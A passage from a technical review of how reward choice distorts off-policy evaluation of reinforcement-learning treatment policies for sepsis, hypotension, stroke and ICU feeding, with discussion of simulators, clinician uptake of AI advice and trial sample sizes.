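The five policies that ignore the patient's condition are not trained on the reward, so any change in their ranking comes from the scoring. The policy of never treating scores higher than the clinicians' policy under the survival and SOFA rewards, but lower under NEWS2.

Luo and colleagues discount by 0.99 per step and follow patients for at most 72 hours, or 18 steps. A patient who survives to the end of that window has a return of 100 × 0.99<sup>17</sup>, which is 84.29. Three different policies have this score and also match one another under the other two rewards, so a single patient almost certainly has nearly all the weight in each of those estimates. Similarly, the 86.87 for dosing at clinicians' frequencies is the return of a survivor who stayed for 15 steps.

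When one survivor determines the estimate, the policy always scores higher than the clinicians under the survival reward, because the clinicians' average includes deaths. Under NEWS2, the same survivor received a penalty at each of 18 steps, and the total was slightly worse than the clinicians' average. The reversal comes from scoring one patient's stay with two different rewards, so it is not evidence of what would happen if doctors never treated anyone.

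The results for smaller patient groups fit this explanation. Luo and colleagues divided the test patients into 12 subgroups by how fast and how unevenly their NEWS2 scores changed. In ten of these subgroups, the survival-reward estimate for equal-probability random dosing ranges from −94 to +89, while the clinicians' average stays between 46 and 79. The estimate for random dosing is higher than the clinicians' average in six of the ten. The patient with the largest weight probably survived in some subgroups and died in others, which is much more likely than random dosing saving nearly everyone in one subgroup and killing nearly everyone in the next.

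### How the reward changed the learned policies

Measures of agreement with clinicians do not depend on the reward, so researchers can use them to check whether training on a different reward produced a different policy. One such measure is an F1 score, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement).

| Method | Trained on survival | Trained on SOFA | Trained on NEWS2 |
|---|---|---|---|
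| Imitation of clinicians | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| DQN | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| CQL | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| IQL | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| BCQ | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.23 |

Imitation does not use the reward, so its variation between 0.31 and 0.34 indicates how much these figures change between training runs. The figures for DQN and CQL changed much more. Under NEWS2, DQN learned a policy that hardly ever agreed with clinicians, while CQL moved closer to them.

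IQL's agreement with clinicians barely changed with the reward, but its policy scored well above the clinicians under the survival reward, slightly above them under SOFA and well below them under NEWS2. Most of this change probably comes from the scoring, although two policies can agree with clinicians equally often and still differ from each other. For DQN, both the policy and the scoring changed. Luo and colleagues scored every learned policy under the reward it was trained on, so it is impossible to tell from their results how much each contributed.

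### Why the doubly robust estimates failed

The DR estimator gives an even more extreme reversal. It puts all ten policies above the clinicians under NEWS2 (estimates of −1.55 to −0.14, against −4.39 for the clinicians), but all ten below them under the survival reward (−0.95 to −0.35 against 61.54) and SOFA (−0.76 to −0.25 against 9.47). It also ranks the policy of always giving the highest doses second of the ten under every reward.

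The estimates stay near zero whichever reward is used. Zero is the best possible score under NEWS2 but only the midpoint between survival and death under the survival reward, so an estimate near zero looks excellent under NEWS2 and poor under the survival reward. Most of the NEWS2 estimates are about as large as the penalty for one or two steps. (The survivor who stayed for 18 steps had an average penalty of 0.28 per step.) It seems that the value model did not add up the penalties over the rest of the stay.

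Luo and colleagues traced the problem to both parts of the estimator. Their model of the clinicians' behaviour was accurate for most treatments but made large errors on a minority, mainly those it gave a low probability. Importance sampling divides by these probabilities, so the least accurate predictions produced the largest weights.

In *Dynamic Treatment Regime for Electronic Health Record*, Luo (2025) reports that the value model's errors clustered around 100 under the survival reward and 15 under the SOFA reward. These are the sizes of the rewards for survival and death, so the model had largely failed to predict who would live. Errors were smoother under the NEWS2 reward, probably because that reward arrives gradually. The choice of reward can therefore affect an estimate's accuracy as well as its meaning.

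The DR estimator's poor results are partly due to how its value model was trained. The model predicted outcomes assuming that clinicians make all the later decisions, but a DR estimate needs predictions assuming that the evaluated policy makes them. One of the estimator's two components was therefore wrong by design for every policy except the clinicians' own. The results are strong evidence against this implementation but weaker evidence against DR estimators that use fitted Q evaluation (FQE).

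### Recalibrating the behaviour model

Luo and colleagues tried temperature scaling because earlier work had suggested that better-calibrated treatment probabilities would help. This method divides the behaviour model's raw outputs by a constant, fitted to held-out data, before converting them to probabilities. In this case, it pushed more probabilities towards 0 and 1, which made the largest weights even larger.

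Recalibration moved the NEWS2 estimate for equal-probability random dosing from −3.84 to −4.47, just below the clinicians' value, but the estimate for dosing at clinicians' overall frequencies stayed at −3.78. Under the survival and SOFA rewards, four of the five policies that ignore the patient still scored higher than the clinicians. Several estimates did not change, as expected if a single patient determines each one, because that patient's weight cancels in WIS.

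### Policies trained on three rewards and scored by one

Researchers can compare training rewards fairly by holding the algorithm and its settings fixed, as Tan and colleagues do, or by ranking candidate rewards before training, as *medR* (2026) does with offline measures of fitness. They can also score all the resulting policies by the same evaluation reward, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) did for patients with low blood pressure in *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*.

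They used 15,653 stays from MIMIC-III and four treatments: nothing, fluids, vasopressors, or both. Their policies made recommendations only in 19 "decision regions", groups of similar patients whom clinicians had treated in different ways. They trained one policy on each of three rewards:

- survival at 30 days, worth 1 for survival and 0 for death;
- the recorded risk of death for patients in the same region who received the same treatment, as a penalty at each step;
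- mean arterial pressure, with a penalty between 0 and 1 at each step that grows as pressure falls, and a further penalty of 1 for death.

The evaluation reward was almost the same as the blood-pressure reward. It used each patient's own pressure readings instead of the average for the region, and again subtracted 1 for death. Zhang and colleagues used WIS to score all three policies and current practice on this reward.

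| Policy | WIS estimate | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Current practice | −0.67 | 1,000 |
| Trained on blood pressure | −0.44 | 771 |
| Trained on risk of death | −0.48 | 785 |
| Trained on survival | −0.30 | 705 |

Zhang and colleagues describe the effective sample size only as roughly how much of the data the estimate used. The clinicians' weights are all 1, so each of the five random samples behind these figures probably contained about 1,000 stays. So more than two thirds of the patients contribute to each estimate, compared with the handful in the sepsis studies. The improvement is partly real, because the policies make few decisions and choose only among treatments that clinicians often gave. But it also comes partly from capping the weights at their 95th percentile, which raises the effective sample size but biases the estimate.

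All four rows were scored with the same reward, so the comparison is well defined, but it mostly reflects blood pressure. About 11% of the patients died, so deaths account for at most 0.11 of the clinicians' −0.67, and a policy could gain no more than that by preventing every death. The survival-trained policy gained 0.37, so most of its advantage must come from smaller penalties during the stay. Those could reflect better blood pressure or fewer penalised steps, since the analysis dropped the time patients spent outside the decision regions.

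It is also odd that the policy trained on survival scored best. The policy trained on blood pressure was optimized for almost exactly the reward used in the evaluation, so with an accurate model and accurate estimates it should have scored highest or close to it. The simplified model of 19 regions, the capped weights and sampling error could each explain the result, so the ranking is weak evidence that survival is the better reward to train on.

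Zhang and colleagues found that the three policies made largely similar recommendations, despite the differences in their scores. In one region with borderline low blood pressure and otherwise reassuring measurements, the policies trained on survival and on risk of death recommended no treatment, while the policy trained on blood pressure favoured vasopressors, as clinicians did. In the two regions with the lowest pressures, two of the three policies recommended no treatment. Zhang and colleagues suggest that any treatment looked futile in these patients' records. Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern in sepsis, and a favourable overall score did not rule it out.

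Zhang and colleagues also estimated how much each policy would reduce lactate, which none of the rewards included. The estimated reduction was 0.06 under current practice and 0.08 under the policies trained on blood pressure and on survival. This small difference suggests that much of the trained policies' apparent benefit is specific to the reward used to evaluate them.

### Changing the weight on survival

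Bansal and Sharma varied the reward more finely, using the eleven weightings of mortality and length of stay described earlier. Three of their six policies stayed fixed, so the reversal between imitation and DDQN came entirely from the scoring.

The other three policies take the weights as an input, so their recommendations can change with the weights. Bansal and Sharma favour one of these, a sequence model called PEDA DT, because its estimated values stayed high across the weightings. The FQE estimates only partly support this choice. PEDA DT leads at seven of the eleven weightings, but by 0.004 or less at three of those. When only mortality counts, its value is 0.529, the same as imitation's and below the 0.574 of DDQN, which cannot adapt to the weights. WIS ranks PEDA DT above DDQN at that weighting, with values of 0.913 and 0.664, but the confidence interval for PEDA DT is 0.621 wide.

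The two estimators' results differ even more for Conditioned CPQL, another adaptable method. When only length of stay counts, it ranks second of the six policies under WIS and last under FQE. Such differences make it hard to attribute any change across the table to the policy adapting.

A more direct test of adaptation would vary the weights given to the policy separately from the weights used for scoring. If PEDA DT adapts usefully, it should score better on mortality with weights that favour survival than with weights that favour short stays, and worse on length of stay. Bansal and Sharma changed both sets of weights together, so their results cannot show whether it does.

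### Subtracting the patient's prognosis from the reward

Some changes to the reward should also make no difference to the comparison. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, the stroke study from August 2026, includes a large experiment with such a change. It covers acute stroke rather than intensive care but uses the same methods. The data come from 44,894 patients at 20 South Korean hospitals, with two treatment decisions per patient, one in the acute phase and one at discharge. Each decision is a choice among six strategies built from drugs that prevent clots, with or without a statin.

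The standard reward is based on disability three months after the stroke, measured on the modified Rankin Scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). It subtracts a sixth of that score, with an extra penalty for death and a bonus for near-complete recovery. In the FQE estimates, a policy trained with CQL scored 0.0069 higher than the doctors (p = 0.048). With an added penalty for patients who deteriorated in the first 72 hours, the gain rose to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). The larger gain equals only about 0.06 of a point on the Rankin scale, but a reader could easily take its p-value as strong evidence of a benefit.

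The study then removed each patient's baseline prognosis from the reward, a step called residualisation. A machine learning model predicted the three-month score from 743 features known at admission, none of them treatments. It explained about 70% of the variation between patients. The new reward is the predicted score minus the actual one, divided by six. A patient with a predicted score of 4 who ends up at 3 earns +0.17, while one with a predicted score of 1 who ends up at 2 earns −0.17, despite being less disabled. The study did the same for early deterioration, which gives a two-by-two design:

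| | Deterioration penalty as recorded | Deterioration penalty residualised |
|---|---|---|
| Three-month outcome as recorded | +0.0101 | about +0.006 |
| Three-month outcome residualised | −0.0065 | +0.0025 |

The 0.006 figure is derived from the effects the study reports. With both parts residualised, the gain is no longer distinguishable from zero (p = 0.291). Residualising the outcome alone more than eliminates the gain. The study attributes this to "reward-embedded confounding": three-month disability largely reflects stroke severity at admission, which also influences treatment, and that link can appear as a benefit in the evaluation.

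However, the prediction depends only on the patient's condition at admission, and every patient has exactly two steps, so subtracting it shifts the true value of every policy by the same amount, as potential-based shaping does. A policy's true advantage over the doctors therefore stays the same. If the estimated advantage changes, either the estimate was wrong or something else changed too.

In the main comparison, the residualised reward also dropped the extra penalty for death and the bonus for recovery. The learned policy changed too, as shown by the rise in Kish's effective sample size from 0.21% of patients to 2.5%, because this measure depends on the policy and not on the reward.

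In two cleaner comparisons, the rewards differ only by a quantity fixed at admission, so the same policy is best under both rewards and has the same true advantage. The first comparison is in the bottom row of the table. Its estimates are −0.0065 and +0.0025, a difference almost as large as the original gain, though the study reports that the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.279). The second used disability after one year for 35,744 patients. When the final reward changed, the estimated gain fell from +0.0133 (p = 0.001) to −0.0004 (p = 0.843).

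The experiment shows convincingly that these small gains are unreliable, but not that confounding accounts for all of the change. Confounding is still a plausible cause. The evaluation's state had 421 features and the prediction model had 743, so subtracting the prediction could correct for differences between patients that FQE did not account for. Another possible cause is that FQE estimates small treatment effects more accurately when it no longer has to fit large differences in prognosis.

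The study calls residualisation a diagnostic stress test, not an estimate of treatment's causal effect. One reason it gives is that patients' features at admission also predict their treatment, so the prediction may absorb some of the treatment's real benefit. It estimates this loss at no more than 27%. After residualising the outcome in the standard reward, the study found a gain of 0.0033. Correcting for a 27% loss would raise that to about 0.0045, still under 3% of a Rankin point.

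### Why the E-value did not detect the problem

Before residualising the reward, the study calculated an E-value, a common check for hidden confounding. The E-value is the smallest risk ratio that an unmeasured factor would need to have with both treatment and outcome to explain away a result. The gain of 0.0101 had an E-value of 18.37, which would normally suggest that only an implausibly strong hidden factor could account for it.

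But an E-value concerns only unmeasured factors and assumes that the analysis adjusted properly for the measured ones. Stroke severity was in the records, so an error in handling it could produce the whole gain and still leave the E-value high.

The E-value of 18.37 is also less impressive than it looks. E-values apply to risk ratios, and the study had a difference between two policy values, so it converted one to the other with

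$$\widehat{RR} = \exp\left(\frac{|\text{gain}|}{\text{standard error}}\right)$$

This formula gives the same gain a larger E-value when the estimate is more precise, whereas an ordinary E-value for a point estimate depends on the size of the effect. The study reports that the conversion is non-standard and that the E-value for the same gain is 18, 36 or 302, depending on how many of the 15 cross-validation results are counted as independent.

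### Direct Q-values and fitted Q evaluation

The 5-to-131-fold gap mentioned earlier between direct Q-values, the learning algorithms' own value estimates, and FQE estimates comes from about 450 training runs in the same study. The study suggests that gains of 0.10 to 0.32 reported from direct Q-values might shrink to between 0.001 and 0.003 under FQE, but calls this speculative. The ratio varies too much between data sets and algorithms to serve as a correction factor. It also does not apply to the AI Clinician, whose paper the study criticises, because its developers scored that policy by WIS rather than direct Q-values. The gain of 0.0101 was itself an FQE estimate, so replacing direct Q-values with FQE removes one large error but does not make a small improvement credible.

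Researchers could adapt the residualisation test to intensive care by keeping the policy fixed, subtracting a prediction made at admission from the reward, and scoring the policy again. Any change in the policy's estimated advantage would be an error in the estimate. They would need to subtract the prediction at the first step, because discounting would make the effect of subtracting it at the last step depend on the length of stay.

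## Other ways to compare policies trained under different rewards

Researchers can also compare policies without estimating their values. The most common way is to find patients whose doctors happened to treat them much as a policy would have, and check whether those patients did better than the rest. The outcome measure can be survival or anything else in the records, and it doesn't depend on the reward used to train the policy.

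### Plots of dose differences

In the simplest version, researchers group time steps by the difference between the dose the patient received and the dose the policy recommends, then plot the mortality in each group. A U-shaped plot, with the lowest mortality where the difference is zero, seems to show that patients do best when their doctors give the dose the policy recommends.

Gottesman and colleagues found this U shape for their learned sepsis policy. They made the same plots for random dosing and for never treating anyone, and all the plots had a similar shape. For vasopressors, the three policies were indistinguishable.

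They found two causes. For a policy of never treating, the difference is the dose the patient received, so the plot shows only that sicker patients get more treatment and die more often. The other policies look similar because of how researchers sort doses into levels. Most doses are small and a few are very large, so when the levels are quartiles, a typical dose in any level but the highest is close to zero on the scale of the plot. Random dosing picks the highest level one time in five, and its other recommendations look almost the same on the plot as no treatment.

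Levels of equal width would reduce the second problem, but nearly all patients would then fall into the lowest few levels. Gottesman and colleagues recommend avoiding such plots and asking clinicians to review the policy instead.

### A regression on distance from the policy

Tan and colleagues developed a more careful version of this method to compare rewards without off-policy evaluation. Evaluating their policies under the same reward would also have made them comparable, but their method has the added advantage of using every patient without importance weights.

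One of the four rewards, CN-PR, comes from discharge summaries. A language model reads each summary and scores the hospital stay from 1 (an abrupt death) to 5 (survival with a good recovery). On 150 summaries, its scores matched doctors' scores about as closely as the doctors' scores matched one another. A neural network then learns a reward for each state and treatment so that higher-scoring stays tend to have higher total rewards. The other three rewards were survival, SOFA with lactate, and NEWS2. The learning algorithm and its settings were the same for all four.

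For each test patient *i*, they calculated an average distance between the care given and the policy's recommendations:

$$\bar d_i=\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{k}\sqrt{\left(\Delta^{\text{fluid}}_{i,k}\right)^2+\left(\Delta^{\text{vaso}}_{i,k}\right)^2}$$

Each Δ is the gap between the recommended treatment level and the one the clinician chose at step *k*. They then regressed each outcome on this distance, adjusting for age, other illnesses, SOFA score, lactate, mechanical ventilation and shock index (heart rate divided by systolic blood pressure). The table shows how outcomes changed with each standard deviation of extra distance. The odds ratios are converted from the reported coefficients.

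| Distance from | Odds ratio for death | Support-free days in the first week | Hours until shock resolved | Fluid per step (mL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CN-PR policy | 1.62 | −0.84 | +7.8 | +61 |
| SOFA and lactate policy | 1.65 | −0.64 | +5.4 | +17 |
| Survival policy | 1.65 | −0.62 | +5.1 | +18 |
| NEWS2 policy | 1.36 | −0.49 | +6.5 | +32 |
| Random dosing | 0.99 | +0.21 | −4.2 | +15 |

For each learned policy, patients whose care differed more from it died more often and had fewer support-free days. Tan and colleagues conclude that the CN-PR policy is about as well aligned with survival as the policies trained on outcomes, and better aligned with recovery. They stress that these associations do not establish causation.

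They repeated the analysis on 4,404 patients from Amsterdam. They trained a version of the CN-PR reward on the Boston data, using only variables that both databases contain, and applied it unchanged in Amsterdam. They then trained new policies on the Amsterdam patients. The CN-PR policy again had the strongest association with support-free days (−0.59, against −0.34 to −0.52 for the others). Its odds ratio for death was 1.72, slightly below 1.79 for the survival policy and 1.82 for the SOFA policy.

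The ranking of the policies was less stable on other outcomes. For time to shock resolution, the NEWS2 policy fell from second place to last. A similar result at a second hospital, in Amsterdam, does little to rule out confounding, because doctors there also give more treatment to sicker patients.

### Whether the adjustments are enough

The regression improves on Gottesman and colleagues' plots, which did not adjust for severity. But its covariates describe patients at baseline, while the distance is measured over up to 72 hours of treatment.

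Suppose 1,000 patients look identical on arrival. Half of them improve and receive no vasopressor, and 5% of this half die. The other half get worse and receive high doses, and 35% of them die, though 60% would have died without the drug. If we compare their treatment with a policy of never treating, the distance is zero for the first half and large for the second. The patients whose care matched the policy had one seventh of the mortality of the others, and no baseline covariate can explain the difference. But following the policy would raise overall mortality from 20% to 32.5%.

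A learned policy responds when a patient gets worse, so its bias should be smaller. But if it recommends less treatment than doctors give to deteriorating patients, the bias is in the same direction. This may affect the CN-PR policy most. Each standard deviation of distance from it was associated with 61 mL more fluid per step, compared with 17 or 18 mL for the SOFA and survival policies. Tan and colleagues take this as a sign that the CN-PR policy achieves good outcomes with less treatment. It could also mean that distance from this policy largely measures how much treatment a patient needed.

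Two of the outcomes are also defined partly by treatment. A day on a vasopressor is not support-free, and shock does not count as resolved while the patient is on one. If distance from a policy rises with the vasopressor dose, support-free days will fall as distance grows, even if the drug helped. The CN-PR policy did best on these two outcomes but had no advantage on mortality, which is not defined by treatment.

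Tan and colleagues included random dosing to check that distance from an arbitrary policy would not predict outcomes, but this check can miss confounding. For a single treatment with levels 0 to 4, the average gap between the clinician's choice and a random level is 2 if the clinician gives nothing, 1.2 at level 2, and 2 again at level 4. Distance from random dosing is therefore greatest for untreated patients, who are at low risk, and for the most heavily treated patients, who are at high risk. The two groups' opposite effects can cancel, leaving an odds ratio near 1 even when confounding is strong.

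The cancellation was also incomplete. In Boston, patients whose care was further from random dosing came out of shock 4.2 hours sooner, as one would expect if many of them needed little treatment. In Amsterdam, the odds ratio for death was 1.27 for random dosing and 1.36 for the NEWS2 policy, with overlapping confidence intervals. By the method's logic, random dosing would be almost as well aligned with survival as a policy trained on NEWS2. Tan and colleagues describe the results for random dosing as "weak or inconsistent", but the Amsterdam result is not small and is unlikely to be due to chance.

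A policy of never treating would be a better check, because distance from it equals the dose. Their comparison does not include one, so Gottesman and colleagues' objection still stands.

A policy trained to imitate clinicians is another useful check, because its value should be close to theirs. *DeepEN* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) included one when it applied a similar regression to tube feeding in intensive care. Patients whose care differed more from the imitation policy died less often, with an odds ratio of 0.42 per unit of distance. This would imply that typical care is harmful, but the paper's doubly robust estimates put the imitation policy's value at 8.17, close to the clinicians' 8.11. The regression was therefore misleading about a policy whose quality researchers already knew.

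The regression estimates the slope of the relation between distance and outcome, so even without confounding it would not estimate how many patients would survive under a policy. Because Tan and colleagues standardised the distances separately for each policy, a policy that differs slightly from practice could have the same slope as one that differs greatly.

### Converting a policy's value into mortality

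*DeepEN* also converts a policy's value into an estimated death rate. Its policy sets calories, protein and water every four hours. The reward is +15 for survival or −15 for death, plus smaller rewards for keeping glucose, phosphate and sodium within their target ranges.

Tan and colleagues trained a model to predict returns under the clinicians' own care, grouped patients by predicted return, and plotted the observed mortality in each group. They then made a doubly robust estimate of each policy's value and read off the mortality at that value from the plot. For comparison, the last column of the table shows the result of a simpler calculation. Without discounting or biomarker rewards, a mortality of *m* gives a value of 15(1 − 2*m*), which can be solved for *m*.

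| Policy | Estimated value | Mortality read from the curve | Mortality from the simple formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 8.11 | 22.8% | 23.0% |
| Imitation of clinicians | 8.17 | 22.6% | 22.8% |
| Feeding guidelines | 7.52 | 25.2% | 24.9% |
| Random feeding | 5.73 | 28.7% | 30.9% |
| DeepEN | 9.48 | 18.8% | 18.4% |

The two mortality columns are close, so the curve makes the values easier to interpret but adds little new evidence. Any error in the doubly robust estimate carries over to the death rate.

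The curve can also mislead. Patients with high predicted returns are mostly those who were less ill, so the curve mainly shows that healthier patients survive more often. Using it for a new policy assumes that a gain in return from better feeding lowers mortality as much as the same gain from being healthier. If a policy's extra return came entirely from steadier sodium levels, the curve would still predict lower mortality, even if steadier sodium did not improve survival. The clinicians' calibrated mortality of 22.8% is close to the 22.5% observed in the test patients, but this checks the curve only for the care those patients received.

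Mortality provides a common scale for policies trained on different rewards, and Tan and colleagues used it to compare six weights for the biomarker rewards. Estimated mortality was 22.1% when the policy learned from survival alone, 18.8% at the weight they chose, and 22.0% at the highest weight. The estimated improvement over clinicians ranges from 0.7 to 4.0 percentage points depending on the reward, and the best of six estimates tends to be too optimistic. A four-point reduction from feeding alone would also be surprising, since trials of more and less aggressive feeding have had mixed results.

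### Scoring each policy under several rewards

Cross off-policy evaluation uses the standard estimators but scores each policy under several rewards. Dutch researchers introduced it in 2024 for policies that set the oxygen concentration and end-of-breath pressure on ventilators, using data from 1,118 intensive care admissions for covid-19. One part of the reward was for gas exchange during the stay, and the other was for the final outcome, which combined survival, length of stay and discharge destination. The researchers trained policies under six weightings of the two parts, then scored each policy under the other five.

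Researchers evaluated 138,240 policies, and 17,182 did well in the first round. When they changed the weighting, 44% of those 17,182 no longer did well. A good score under a policy's own training reward was therefore often specific to that reward.

Passing this test is less informative than failing it. A policy's true advantage over the clinicians changes linearly with the weight on gas exchange, so if it is positive at the lowest and highest weights, it is also positive at the four between them. The six estimates also use the same patients and importance weights, so if one patient with a very large importance weight had good oxygen levels and survived, the policy will look good under all six weightings.

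This is a serious concern because the average admission lasted 12.8 days and the policies made a decision every hour, or about 300 per patient. The test set had only about 335 admissions, and with so many candidate policies, some were likely to pass by luck. One model whose policies did well in both rounds gave unusually low values to one combination of high pressure and high oxygen, so its policies would probably seldom recommend it. The researchers thought this bias might disqualify the model from clinical use, although its policies' recommendations looked clinically reasonable. They found the bias by examining the model's values for each treatment, after both rounds of scoring had missed it.

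### Choosing a reward before training

*medR* addresses an earlier decision, which reward to train on. A language model writes several candidate reward functions, and the researchers calculate each candidate's total reward for every recorded stay. They judge the candidates by how well these totals correlate with three things:

- survival and a stable SOFA score;
- how recent the patient's measurements were;
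- how much the patient's condition improved, minus a penalty for the dose.

They then choose a candidate that is a good compromise among the three. This takes little computation and can rule out a reward that gives higher totals to patients who die. But all three measures describe patients under the clinicians' care. A reward can correlate well with survival in the records because it reflects how ill patients were, so the correlation does not show what a policy would do to maximise that reward.

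The measures also have problems. As written, the formula for SOFA stability counts the time a patient's score stays close to its starting value, so a patient whose score improves from 12 to 2 loses credit, just as one whose score worsens would. The measure for recent data could favour sicker patients, since staff test them more often.

To compare the resulting policies, the researchers used weighted importance sampling with one common reward, which a different language model had written. This is the right kind of comparison for policies trained on different rewards. For sepsis, the results were:

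| Policy trained on | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians (for comparison) | −54.50 | −55.49 to −53.51 |
| Survival only | −45.34 | −46.53 to −44.02 |
| SOFA and survival combined | −17.73 | −18.93 to −16.63 |
| SOFA only | −13.12 | −14.03 to −12.24 |
| *medR* reward | −12.37 | −13.12 to −11.63 |

The *medR* policy and the one trained on SOFA alone have overlapping intervals, so the data give little evidence of a difference between them. The paper reports a 77.3% improvement over clinicians, but that percentage depends on where zero falls on the scale. Adding 100 to every score would change it to 93% without changing the policies.

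The gap between the clinicians and the best policies is also suspiciously large. A sepsis stay could include up to 72 hourly decisions, so a few patients may determine each estimate. The negative totals suggest that the common reward subtracts points at most steps. If so, patients with short stays would score close to zero, and the policies could look much better than the clinicians because importance sampling had kept mainly short stays.

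### Simulators learned from records

With a simulator, researchers could easily compare policies trained under different rewards by running each one on the same simulated patients and counting deaths or any other outcome. In *EHR-MPC*, Pickard, Qi and colleagues (2026) built a simulator from the records of 36,930 intensive care patients at eight American hospitals. They converted each record into a sequence of events, such as lactate results or drug doses, and trained a model to predict the next event, much as a language model predicts the next word.

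One treatment method plans anew at each decision instead of following a fixed policy. It simulates the patient's future under several possible treatment plans, scores the simulated futures with a chosen reward, and recommends the first treatment in the best plan. It repeats the process when new data arrive. Doctors could therefore change the reward without retraining the model.

Pickard and colleagues compared this method with Q-networks, a standard form of reinforcement learning. Under weighted importance sampling, both methods scored above the clinicians, with similar values and overlapping intervals. Their method outperformed Q-networks only in the simulator. They regard agreement between the two evaluations as stronger evidence than either alone, but the evaluations agree only in placing both methods above the clinicians.

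The simulator and the planning method use the same kind of model, so the method might benefit from the model's mistakes. To check this, Pickard and colleagues made the treatment plans with an early version of the model, saved 40% of the way through training, and scored them with a later one. The method's advantage shrank somewhat but remained, which makes it less likely that the method relies on quirks of a single version. But both versions learned from the same records, so confounding in those records would affect both.

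Another of their experiments suggests that it does. They took severely ill patients, added repeated doses of a drug to the record, and let the model predict mortality over the simulated course:

| Doses added | Steroids | Vasopressors | Antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 49% | 44% |
| 4 | 41% | 58% | 44% |
| 10 | 37% | 73% | 41% |
| 20 | 12% | 52% | 50% |

Predicted mortality rose from 49% to 73% as the number of vasopressor doses went from one to ten. The drug could be harmful at high doses, but the rise probably also reflects the fact that dying patients receive more of it. For steroids, predicted mortality fell from 38% to 12%. Pickard and colleagues note that the use of steroids in sepsis is still contested after more than 60 randomised trials. If steroids prevented two thirds of deaths, the first few trials would have shown it.

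When the aim was to reduce mortality, Pickard and colleagues' method recommended more steroids than clinicians gave. They count this in its favour, because a review of the trials found that steroids probably reduce mortality. Steroids may have this effect, but the simulator greatly exaggerates it, so any policy that gives more steroids is likely to do well in the simulator. They acknowledge that the model's forecasts may be unreliable for treatments that are rare in the data, and they name its accuracy as the main limitation of their work.

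### What doctors do with the advice

All these methods score a policy as if doctors would follow it exactly, but a hospital would almost certainly use it as advice. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) showed 24 intensive care clinicians the AI Clinician's recommendations for real patient cases. Some ignored the advice throughout, some accepted at least part of it in every decision, and some either accepted or overrode each recommendation as a whole. The rest negotiated, for example by following one part of a recommendation and changing or delaying another. Explanations made clinicians more confident but did not seem to change how often they followed the advice.

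In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment to measure whether advice led to better decisions. They first evaluated their own system on the records of 6,928 patients. The system, which is not a reinforcement learning policy, finds similar patients in the records and recommends the treatment with the lowest mortality among them. Under weighted importance sampling, its value was 2.97 higher than the clinicians' (95% interval 1.22 to 4.61). For patients with abnormal results in many organ systems, its value was 2.98 lower than the clinicians', although the interval for this difference includes zero. The drop relative to simpler cases was statistically significant.

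They then gave 228 American critical care physicians up to six complex written cases. Five sepsis experts had already rated every possible treatment for each case without seeing the system's advice. The researchers called a decision optimal if it had the highest rating. Each physician saw one of three kinds of advice and decided one case without any.

| Advice | Optimal decisions | Optimal decisions if physicians had always followed the advice |
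|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation chose much better treatments than the one recommended. When the recommendation was poor, they often chose a similar treatment that the experts rated more highly. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that the disagreement prompted the physicians to think again about the patient. However, none of the three kinds of advice was significantly better than no advice, and the gain from 47.1% to 56.3% could be due to chance (p = 0.077).

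The policy with the higher value may not be more useful for advising doctors. A policy that is usually right could lead to worse care than a less accurate one if its mistakes are harder for doctors to notice and correct.

A panel of experts could also compare policies trained on different rewards by rating their recommendations for the same cases, without knowing which policy made them. This would need no reward formula or importance weights. But the ratings would reflect what experts already believe, so a policy that had found something better than accepted practice might score badly. Six cases are also far too few to represent everyone with sepsis, and neither experiment measured patient outcomes.

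### Testing policies in a trial

None of these comparisons followed patients whom doctors had treated according to a learned policy. Only three of the 50 healthcare studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed had tested a policy prospectively on people, and as of early 2023 nobody had tested the AI Clinician this way in a clinical setting. Some developers propose starting with silent deployment, in which the system makes recommendations in real time but doctors do not see them. That would show whether the system works with live data and how often it disagrees with doctors, but not whether its advice helps.

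A randomised trial assigns patients at random to three groups, whose doctors receive advice from policy A, policy B or neither. The groups are then alike on average, even in ways that nobody recorded. Researchers can compare the groups' outcomes directly, counting every patient equally, without estimating why doctors chose each treatment or predicting what would have happened under another one.

A trial can also compare policies without using their training rewards. If researchers choose survival at 90 days as the main outcome before the trial starts, they can directly compare a policy trained on NEWS2 with one trained on survival. They still have to decide which outcome matters most, but they cannot switch to a more favorable one after seeing the results.

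The main cost is the number of patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between mortality rates *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n=\frac{7.84\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

| Mortality in the two groups | Patients per group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 22.8% and 18.8% (the DeepEN estimate) | 1,600 | 3,200 |
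| 20% and 18% | 6,000 | 12,000 |
| 20% and 19% | 24,600 | 49,200 |

By the same formula, the CLASSIC trial of fluids, with 1,554 patients, could reliably detect only differences of about seven percentage points or more. Fifty hospitals each enrolling two patients a week would need more than two years to enroll 12,000 patients, plus time for follow-up. Adding a third group, to compare two policies with each other and with usual care, would raise the total to 18,000.

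Several things could increase these numbers. If doctors follow only part of the advice and patients get half the benefit, the trial needs about four times as many patients. The smaller benefit is still the right one to measure, since a hospital using the policy would get the same. Doctors may also apply what they learn from the advice to patients in the comparison group. Researchers can avoid this by assigning whole hospitals to each group, but patients in the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes, so each additional patient adds less information. With 200 patients per hospital and a correlation of 0.01 between their outcomes, the trial would need about three times as many patients.

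A trial needs far fewer patients if its outcome is measured in days. If support-free days have a standard deviation of 2.5, about 400 patients per group would be enough to detect a difference of half a day. But a policy could gain support-free days just by withholding vasopressors, and a trial of that size could easily miss an increase in deaths of several percentage points.
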